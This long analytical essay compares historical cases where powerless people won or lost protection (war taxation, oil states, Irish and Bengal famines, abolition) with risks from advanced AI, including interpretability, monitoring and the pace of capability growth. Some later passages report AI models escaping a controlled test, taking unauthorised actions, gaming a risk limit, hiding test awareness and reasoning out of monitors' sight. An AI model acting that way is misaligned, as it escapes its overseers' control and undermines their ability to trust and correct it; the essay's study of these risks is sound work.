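British taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson count this among the results of a wider franchise, but the First World War was also fought during that period. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined taxes in twenty countries over two centuries for *Taxing the Rich* (2016) and concluded that extending the vote did not by itself lead to heavy taxes on the rich, whereas wars fought by mass armies did. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. Top rates rose much less in countries that stayed out of the war, such as the Netherlands.

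They argue that conscription changed what voters thought was fair. A state that forced poor men to fight while factory owners profited from the war had trouble refusing the demand to "conscript wealth" too. The cost of war alone does not explain why governments taxed the rich so much more heavily than before, since a government can raise money from everybody.

This is some of the strongest evidence for the thesis. The evidence also includes the later fall in top tax rates, as rich countries replaced mass armies with smaller professional forces and precise weapons. Scheve and Stasavage think the old argument for taxing the rich lost its force. Governments also cut taxes for other reasons, including fear that capital would move abroad, so the timing alone cannot show how much the change in warfare mattered.

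Military service did not always bring rewards, and some rewards went to people who had not served. Prussia conscripted men for a century while keeping an electoral system that gave the votes of the rich more weight. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to younger servicemen from the age of 19. Women could vote only if they were over 30 and met a property qualification, which excluded most of the young women who had worked in munitions factories.

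### Governments that live on oil

Some governments need little tax from their people because they sell oil. Political scientists use the term *resource curse* for the finding that such wealth often leaves a country poorer or worse governed. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that AI revenue would have the same effect. Governments pay for schools and courts partly because educated, secure citizens produce more to tax. If the money came from a few AI companies instead, that reason would disappear. Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, which runs out and still needs some workers.

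How well the comparison works depends on whether oil itself made countries less democratic. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for police. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons confuse the effect of oil with other differences between countries. Saudi Arabia's king, for example, already ruled without an elected parliament when prospectors found oil there in 1938. When Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to 1800, they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as oil income grew.

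Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over the oilfields in the 1970s. They found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies after the takeovers, which explains why the long record and the recent one differ. On this evidence, oil money helps existing autocrats stay in power, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies.

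Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. *Why Democracies Survive*, an article based on cases since 1920, concludes that democracy is very likely to last in rich countries whose wealth comes from industry rather than from oil or minerals. Income from AI might resemble industrial wealth if it were spread over thousands of firms and their staff, or oil wealth if it went to a handful of companies with few workers.

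Kuwait lies between these cases. The Carnegie Endowment (2008) described lively elections with a 70 percent turnout in a country where oil supplied over 90 percent of government income. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

Some rulers with oil money provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. From 1971 to 2010, Oman cut child deaths from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while Equatorial Guinea's infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that oil-rich rulers become generous when they face a serious threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did in the 1960s and 1970s. This supports the thesis in one respect, since people without economic leverage won concessions because they could threaten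 revolt. It also suggests that they might lose those concessions if surveillance and armed drones made revolt hopeless.

### Famine in Ireland and Bengal

If the thesis is right, people with nothing to withhold should fare worst in a disaster. Potato blight reached Ireland in 1845, and by 1852 about a million people had died and at least another million had left. Ireland elected members of the British Parliament, but less than 2 percent of Irish people could vote. Many landlords no longer needed their poorest tenants, because cattle had become more profitable than small plots.

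The government showed that it could feed people when its soup kitchens in Ireland supplied about three million meals a day in the summer of 1847. It closed them that autumn and left relief to Irish taxpayers, many of whom were nearly bankrupt. Anyone holding more than a quarter of an acre had to give up the excess to qualify for help, which made it easier for landlords to clear their estates. The Treasury spent about £8 million on the famine, part of it as loans.

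Beliefs also influenced famine relief. Charles Trevelyan, the official in charge of relief spending, thought that generous help would make the Irish dependent and saw the famine as the work of Providence. Britain also had a financial crisis in 1847. But ministers could act on harsh beliefs because the victims had almost no way to punish them.

In Bengal, then under British rule, between two and three million people died in the famine of 1943 and the epidemics that followed. Officials and employers supplied cheap rice to workers in Calcutta's factories, docks and railways, which Britain needed for its war with Japan. Most of the dead came from the countryside, where landless labourers and fishermen had to pay market prices that rose far beyond their wages. The famine closely fits Kulveit and colleagues' thesis, because officials and employers protected the people who mattered to the war effort.

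Economists and historians disagree about the cause of the Bengal famine. Amartya Sen calculated in 1981 that Bengal's food supply was only about 5 percent below its average over the previous five years. He blamed rising prices, which left labourers unable to buy the available food. Peter Bowbrick and Mark Tauger replied that the harvest figures were unreliable and that the real shortage was much larger. If they are right, the authorities had less food to distribute, and their decision about who received it first mattered even more.

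Sen also claims that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers report hunger early, and a government that ignores it may lose the next election. *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Bengal, published photographs of the dying in August 1943, and a new viceroy sent in the army to distribute food that autumn. Independent India has had no famine on that scale. Critics point to deaths from hunger under elected governments in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Far fewer people died in these cases than in 1943, so whether they refute Sen depends on how many deaths make a famine. Democracies have also tolerated much everyday malnutrition, as Sen stresses.

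Famine rarely threatens more than a small minority, and the hungry may have no work to withhold and too few votes to decide an election. He argues that a government acts because other voters would be ashamed or angry if it did not. If he is right, people can have political protection even when nobody needs their labour, as long as elections remain meaningful.

### Slavery and concessions to the powerless

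Slavery exposes a weakness in the thesis as Kulveit and colleagues state it, because being needed helps people only if they can refuse to work. Caribbean planters depended completely on enslaved workers but used violence to make them work. After the Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's population, labour became scarce and wages rose in England, but in the following centuries landlords across much of eastern Europe forced peasants into serfdom.

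Enslaved people in the British colonies had no votes and could not legally refuse to work, but Parliament abolished slavery there from 1834. Campaigners in Britain had begun organising against the slave trade in 1787, and in 1833 well over a million people signed petitions. In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because the sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher answered in 1977 that the colonies were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape later estimated that the campaign against the trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of national income a year for sixty years. If these later findings are broadly right, self-interest cannot explain abolition.

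Fear of revolt had some influence too. Up to 60,000 enslaved people rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, and the government worried about the cost of suppressing another revolt. The Reform Act had also removed many of the planters' allies from Parliament. When Britain abolished slavery, the government paid slave owners £20 million, two and a half times what it later spent on the Irish famine. It paid the enslaved nothing and made them go on working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838.

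The abolition of slavery weakens the claim that the powerful concede only to people they need. But politicians did need the campaigners, who were taxpayers, customers and, in some cases, voters. If AI took away most people's bargaining power at once, the weak would have fewer such allies.

Governments have also improved people's lives to control them. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan found that many states expanded primary schooling long before they became democratic, often after civil conflict, to teach children to obey. Kulveit and colleagues cite her work as evidence that states needed educated citizens, but it supports only the narrower claim that rulers needed obedient ones. A government that could get obedience through surveillance would have less reason to build schools.

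Competition between states also led rulers to make concessions. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, the Prussian government began to free the serfs, partly to build a stronger country and a more willing army. Rivalry made people valuable to rulers because a state's strength depended on them. If that strength comes to depend on computers and autonomous weapons instead, the same rivalry would push governments to spend on machines.

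### Replies to the thesis

Some critics doubt that people would lose control of AI. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), was unpersuaded by the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks this is because Cowen assumes that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz expects many owners to let their systems run unsupervised, because owners who approve every step will lose to those who do not.

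Mowshowitz accepts the forecast but doubts that people's influence comes from paying taxes, since American politicians still court voters who pay no income tax. He thinks people get their way because they can strike or rebel, and because the work will not get done without them. The historical evidence mostly supports him. It shows the effects of riots and mass armies more clearly than it shows a link between taxation and democracy, which researchers on oil still dispute.

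Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the paper is wrong about who would lose power. Even if wages vanish, people will still own the companies, land and machines, and governments can tax AI systems' earnings heavily. He expects a small group of owners and officials to end up with power, rather than AI, provided the systems do what their owners want. For someone with no shares and no job, it may not matter much which of them holds power. Even a modest shareholder would be more exposed than a saver is today. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends would have no other income if the state took her shares.

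Davidson also thinks a gradual problem leaves time to respond, perhaps with the help of AI advisers. *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* counters that most people would get such advisers from a large company or a government, whose interests might shape the advice.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a sociological critique, Jedlička (2026) objects that the forecast treats people as onlookers. He expects them to resist, as the Luddites did when they smashed textile machines in 1811–12 and farm labourers did in 1830. He adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI by striking in 2023, but they succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts, which is evidence that timing also matters. The earlier machine-breakers were defeated by soldiers and courts, and the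 gains went mostly to other people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, observes that people will still be able to vote and to regulate AI. India's record on famine suggests that this is a real protection, but it lasts only if the laws behind it survive a change in who holds power. Many black people in Louisiana could vote in 1896, but most soon lost that right.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges governments to tax the use of AI models now, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It exaggerates the harm of oil wealth by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but its point about timing follows from Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which people need to secure lasting rights while they can still threaten to withhold something. The tax would be such a right only if later governments found it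 hard to repeal or to divert its revenue.

Since 1982 Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly share of its oil fund's earnings. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, the governor cut the payment by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. In 2018 he dropped his re-election campaign, and voters chose a candidate who had promised to restore the full amount. The new governor did not manage to do so, but the payments have continued, in a state where politicians still need residents' votes.

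## How advanced AI differs from markets, states and supply chains

Alaskans could punish their governor because they knew who had cut their payments, and by how much. Most people cannot see inside a treasury or a stock exchange, but people run both, and others can usually guess what those people want. A regulator who cannot follow a banker's calculations still knows that the banker wants to be rich and fears prison. Many earlier remedies relied on this knowledge of human motives, which may not apply to AI.

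### Who can read whom

The economist Markus Brunnermeier, who proposed a separate market for human traders, has tried to define the difference exactly. By his definition, someone understands a thing well enough to answer a particular question if learning more about what underlies it would not change the answer. A nurse who knows that a drug lowers fever understands it well enough to choose a dose if no discovery about its chemistry would change the right dose.

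*Collective understanding* is understanding spread over many people, none of whom holds all of it, joined by institutions they have reason to trust. They have reason to trust the institutions if at least one person understands each part, and if someone can judge the experts' work, notice when it goes wrong and hold them accountable. Brunnermeier's example is aspirin, which went on sale in 1899 although nobody explained how it worked until 1971. Doctors could still prescribe it safely because trials had shown what it did, and because a drug does not behave differently when people study it. The explanation did not change how doctors treated headaches, but it later helped them use aspirin against heart attacks, so the seventy years without it did harm there.

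People can usually explain and correct a pension office's decisions. The clerk knows the rule, someone in the ministry knows why it exists, and a tribunal can overrule them both. But systems made entirely of people can also lack this understanding and accountability. In 2007, nobody properly understood how many American mortgages would default together, and the rating agencies that endorsed an estimate faced few consequences for being wrong.

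*Asymmetric understanding* means that one party can predict the other's responses, but not vice versa. Brunnermeier illustrates it with the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Korean champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but the move helped it win. The asymmetry over that move ended once the commentators worked out the move's purpose. Opacity alone would not have created the asymmetry, because a program that placed stones at random would also have baffled the commentators but would have lost.

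Language models might gain this kind of advantage because developers train them on much of what people have written about themselves, while the models consist of billions of numbers that nobody wrote. Engineers can record everything that happens inside a model as it rejects a loan application, but they often cannot tell from the record why it did so. Brunnermeier grants that people still know many things that no training data contains, such as how a particular firm works in practice, so the asymmetry could exist in one field and not in another.

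Brunnermeier worries that AI traders could weaken remedies that have worked so far. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise can infer that tin has become scarce, because she knows roughly why other people buy and sell it. If AI traders moved the price for reasons nobody could follow, she would learn less from it. Central banks would have the opposite problem, because their speeches, minutes and past rescues are all on record. AI traders could learn from these when a bank will lend, and arrange to need a loan at that moment. Officials might realise what had happened only afterwards, as the commentators did in 2016. Brunnermeier presents this as a bad case to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

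### Translating a model's activity into words

The best reply is that models may not stay unreadable. Nobody can record every signal in a banker's brain, but researchers can read every number in a model, and they have begun to translate those numbers into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity into a written description, and the other rebuilds the snapshot from that description alone. The training rewards accurate rebuilding, which is possible only if the description carries the information in the snapshot.

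Anthropic used the method to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions showed cases in which the model had registered that it was probably being tested but did not mention this in anything it wrote, and the researchers supported these findings with other methods. The method's weakness is that training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are accurate to a human reader. In principle, the two copies could learn to use sentences that read sensibly but carry the information in some way other than their ordinary meaning.

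Anthropic has become more modest about how much it can explain about its models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported in December that its interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within six to eighteen months. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Google DeepMind's researchers had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

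Lindsey gives a reason why research into models' internal workings is urgent. Until now, the easiest way to check a model has been to read the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

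Some specialists are more hopeful about understanding neural networks. The field lost confidence partly because one unit in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks pack unrelated ideas together. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that faults in the design of early models were to blame. Almost none of the units in the old model's last layer made sense to researchers, but with ordinary design improvements 99 to 100 percent of them do. Even if he is right, knowing what every unit responds to would not explain why a model made a particular decision, just as a ministry's full staff list would not explain why it refused someone a pension.

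Brunnermeier's definition requires that somebody can understand a model and that somebody can act on the findings, but the public does not have to understand it. At present, most of the people with the access to try work for the companies that build the models, and a few are outside evaluators.

### The people inside a company

People sometimes describe companies as superintelligences that society has learned to live with, but companies outperform individuals only on work that they can divide. Boeing can design an airliner that no single engineer could, because it divides the design among many engineers. If Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, a committee of its staff would not have played much better than the best player among them. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet.

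A company is also limited by how fast its staff can think, and it cannot duplicate its best employee. An AI developer can run thousands of copies of its best model at once, each working faster than a person. A sufficiently capable system might help redesign itself, whereas a company can do little to change its managers' brains.

A company's staff also restrain it. A director may refuse to approve something because it is illegal, because she could go to prison, or because she would be ashamed. This restraint can be weak. Tobacco companies, for example, hid the dangers of smoking for decades. But even tobacco executives would have balked at a plan that would kill everyone, including their own children and neighbours. Nobody has shown that an AI system would have an equivalent restraint, so experience with companies is poor evidence that a machine much more capable than people would be safe.

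Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and their co-authors call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. In their account, a model summarises what people have written, much as a price summarises what buyers and sellers know, and has no desires of its own. This account fits a chatbot answering a question better than it fits a model that can browse the web, run programs and spend money for its user.

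Reports from 2026 show why the second kind is harder to classify. In July, OpenAI models escaped a controlled test. Brunnermeier also cites a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs with the developers' safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions during the company's own evaluations and everyday work.

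None of this proves that a model has lasting aims of its own. The OpenAI models were trying to find solutions to the test their operators had given them. A system can break its limits while pursuing only its assigned task. Brunnermeier's example is a trading program that has to earn as much as possible while keeping a standard measure of risk low. Suppose an investment gains $10 on 199 days out of 200 and loses $1,000 on the other. It earns about $5 a day on average, and a measure that ignores the worst 1 percent of days shows no risk at all. A program that follows its instructions perfectly might buy 100 of these, which could lose $100,000 in a day, for a fund that has only $50,000 to lose.

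Human traders and Soviet factory managers have found such tricks too, but a trader who breaks a limit knows that she could lose her job or stand trial. Fines, dismissal and prison worked on markets and offices because people at every level could fear them. With AI, these penalties affect only the people who build and use the system. The law can still hold developers responsible, since they are companies with directors, but those directors must be able to control what they are answerable for.

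### Seventeen doublings in five years

Danzig thinks the law will also be late. In his account, a new technology attracts little regulation while it is unimportant, and people demand controls after they have come to depend on it and something has gone wrong. Societies had centuries to go through this process with markets and bureaucracies. Danzig compares machines to a fence, which can go up quickly, and human institutions to a garden, which has to grow. He adds that "tons" of investment go into the technology, "pounds" into training its users and "ounces" into training its regulators.

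The most widely used measure of AI's pace is the *time horizon*. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time that skilled people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. If a model succeeds at half of the jobs that take a programmer two hours, its time horizon is two hours. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months and reaches up to 27 hours. Five years would hold

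60 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 17

doublings, enough to lengthen the tasks about 100,000 times. Starting from 27 hours, that would take the horizon past a thousand years of one person's work. This is arithmetic and not a forecast. Few trends last that long, and nobody could time a person on a task of that length.

The same arithmetic is more informative for short delays. American exchanges took only a year to adopt circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, one of the quickest remedies on record. A year is long enough for more than three doublings, or a tenfold increase. Robodebt ran for four years before a court ended it, long enough for thirteen doublings. If the trend continued for even a year or two, a rule written for this year's models would often apply to very different ones by the time it took effect.

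AI may also be shortening the time between models. In a study of Anthropic, METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI's contribution to the research. METR warned that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

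The doubling time looks fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The time horizons were much less certain, because a plausible error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

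It is unclear whether the trend extends beyond the kind of task METR mostly tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train on the result. METR has also tried tasks that need judgement. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of a regulator's work is more like these tasks than like programming, so AI might speed up its own development well before it speeds up oversight.

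Forecasters have had trouble predicting AI progress even on tasks that computers can check. In January, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after one new model, she thought her guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's figure in November was close to her first guess, though it came from a new and harder set of tasks.

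### Slow diffusion and "normal technology"

A model can do harm only where people use it, and new technologies have usually spread slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this the central argument of their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products with it, and fitting those products into firms and professions, which is slow. Factory owners, for example, at first used electric motors only to replace their steam engines. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories so that each machine had its own motor. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, and more slowly still in hospitals and other safety-critical workplaces, partly because of regulation. Institutions would then have roughly as much time to adapt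 as they had with earlier technologies.

Critics pointed out that individuals sometimes adopt AI before their institutions do. The blogger Scott Alexander, writing with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cited surveys in which many doctors already consulted chatbots about their patients. The survey in which 57 percent of employees admitted hiding their use of AI at work supports his point. A more serious objection is that AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day they finish it, without persuading a hospital board or rebuilding a factory.

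Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that a "normal" technology can still have large and unpredictable effects. Electricity was normal in their sense, and it changed almost everything. In November 2025 they published a list of points of agreement with the forecasting group. Both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived and spread in the near future. They mostly disagree about whether it will arrive soon, which the term "normal technology" does not rule out.

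Evidence from 2026 supports part of each side's case. American government agencies class only about one in eight of their uses of AI as high-impact, which fits the idea that institutions adopt AI most slowly where mistakes matter most. Investors expected faster change. According to Brunnermeier, fears early in the year that AI agents would replace office software cut the market value of software companies by roughly a fifth within weeks.

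Models have also found real work harder than benchmarks, even inside the companies that build them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test scores with OpenAI's and Google's records of their own work, looking at the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. The forecast lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and the gap had widened since June. Others replied that Anthropic might be well ahead of both companies, and that some of the tasks researchers give models may be impossible for anyone.

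OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. In October, its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March. Success ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. The overall rate doubled in seven months, which is about half as fast as METR's trend, but no legislature has matched that pace.

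Brunnermeier thinks the speed of AI development matters only relative to how quickly people learn. If understanding keeps up, or falls behind and recovers, society copes. He describes two processes that could widen the gap between AI and human understanding. Wider use gives AI companies more to learn from, so their models improve and attract still more use. And as AI agents deal with one another, markets become harder for people to follow, so people hand over more decisions to AI. Beyond some point, which he does not estimate, regulators would no longer understand enough to regulate. People could also narrow the gap by learning faster and building new institutions sooner, so he does not conclude that developers must slow down.

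Danzig points to one advantage over the past. AI is developing in societies that already have courts, auditors and regulators, whereas markets and bureaucracies developed in societies that had no comparable means of controlling them.

### Harms people can learn from and harms they may not

Almost every remedy in the historical record followed a disaster whose survivors could still change the law. Depositors who lost their savings in 1933 could vote, and people wrongly billed under Robodebt could sue. Many harms from AI would also leave people able to change the law, but others might not, or might cause damage that no law could undo.

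| Harm | What people could do afterwards | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions on benefits or loans | Appeal, sue, change the software | Robodebt |
| A crash caused by trading programs | Cancel trades, compensate, rewrite the rules | 6 May 2010 |
| Release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy | Ban it, but not recall the copies | Computer viruses |
| A disease that someone designed with AI's help | Make laws and vaccines, but not revive the dead | Natural pandemics |
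| AI systems that nobody can correct or stop | Perhaps nothing | None |

Once people have downloaded a model, neither its supplier nor a legislature can take it back, even if it turns out to have a dangerous ability. An engineered epidemic would very probably leave survivors and governments, but the first one might kill more people than all the bank failures in history. The last harm in the table is different in kind, because it would remove the people or the powers that every earlier remedy relied on. The same would be true if AI left a small group in permanent control because the group no longer needed anyone else.

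A simple calculation shows why a long delay is tolerable for some harms and not for others. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening each year, and society needs 41 years to find a remedy, as Britain did between the panic of 1825 and that of 1866. The chance that it strikes at least once in that time is

1 − 0.98^41 ≈ 56 percent.

Britain could tolerate a risk of banking panics higher than 2 percent because a panic ruined only some people, and the rest learned from it. The 2 percent figure is made up, and nobody knows the true probability of losing control of AI. But even a much smaller probability would be hard to accept if the first failure left no chance to recover and learn from it.

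Societies have occasionally acted on a warning. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, governments agreed to cut production and prevented most of the damage. It helped that scientists could measure ozone, that only a few companies made most of the gases, and that those companies could develop substitutes. Only a few companies make the most advanced AI models, too, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, and customers have no obvious substitute.

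Small accidents can also serve as warnings. The unauthorised actions of 2026 did limited damage, but OpenAI still paused some of its training twice. Accidents can give warning as long as weaker models make the same mistakes stronger ones would, and people can see them. If later models were better at avoiding detection, the warnings would stop even as the danger grew.

### Where AI is easier to control than an office

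Some of the differences make AI easier to examine. An examiner can give a model the same case twice with one fact changed, whereas a clerk cannot forget the first decision before making the second. To measure whether American employers favoured applicants with white-sounding names, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan had to send out nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Their study, published in 2004, found that applicants with white-sounding names received about 50 percent more calls for interview than those with Black-sounding names. An examiner with access to a hiring model could run the same résumés through it with the names swapped, and repeat the test every week.

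Tests like this could catch faults that individual victims would never notice. If loan software wrongly rejected one applicant in fifty, an examiner who reran 5,000 old applications with known outcomes would expect to find about 100 mistakes. Copies of a model are also identical, so testing one gives information about all of them. One correction reaches every copy, whereas a ministry cannot retrain 100,000 officials overnight. A complete log would also have helped at the Post Office, where managers could claim for years that the records were accurate.

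These advantages depend on access to the model and its logs. The company usually holds both, so an examiner needs a legal right to them. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test undermines the rerun, as Brunnermeier notes. Identical copies are also a weakness, because they share the same faults. Brunnermeier therefore proposes that central banks run drills in which a widely used model fails or its supplier withdraws it, to see whether banks can switch to another. He also suggests that regulators should always have a more capable model than any available to the public, though in practice they would have to get it from the companies they regulate.

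AI could also help write and check the rules. Brunnermeier expects it to read thousands of laws and rulings and find contradictions that no lawyer has time to look for. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists research on *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program always does what its written specification requires. It suggests that language models make such proofs practical for far more software than before. They would prevent many errors of the kind that ruined postmasters. They would not have prevented Robodebt, whose software did what officials asked for despite warnings from their own lawyers.

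AI could write rules that are correct but that no one understands. A benefits law that only a machine could follow might contain no contradictions, yet a clerk would be unable to tell a widow why it had refused her claim. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Brunnermeier cites, observes that AI has become good at producing proofs and checking them formally but remains poor at explaining them, so mathematicians can know that a result is true before any of them understands why. Brunnermeier prefers simple, blunt rules for this reason, although they also forbid some harmless things.
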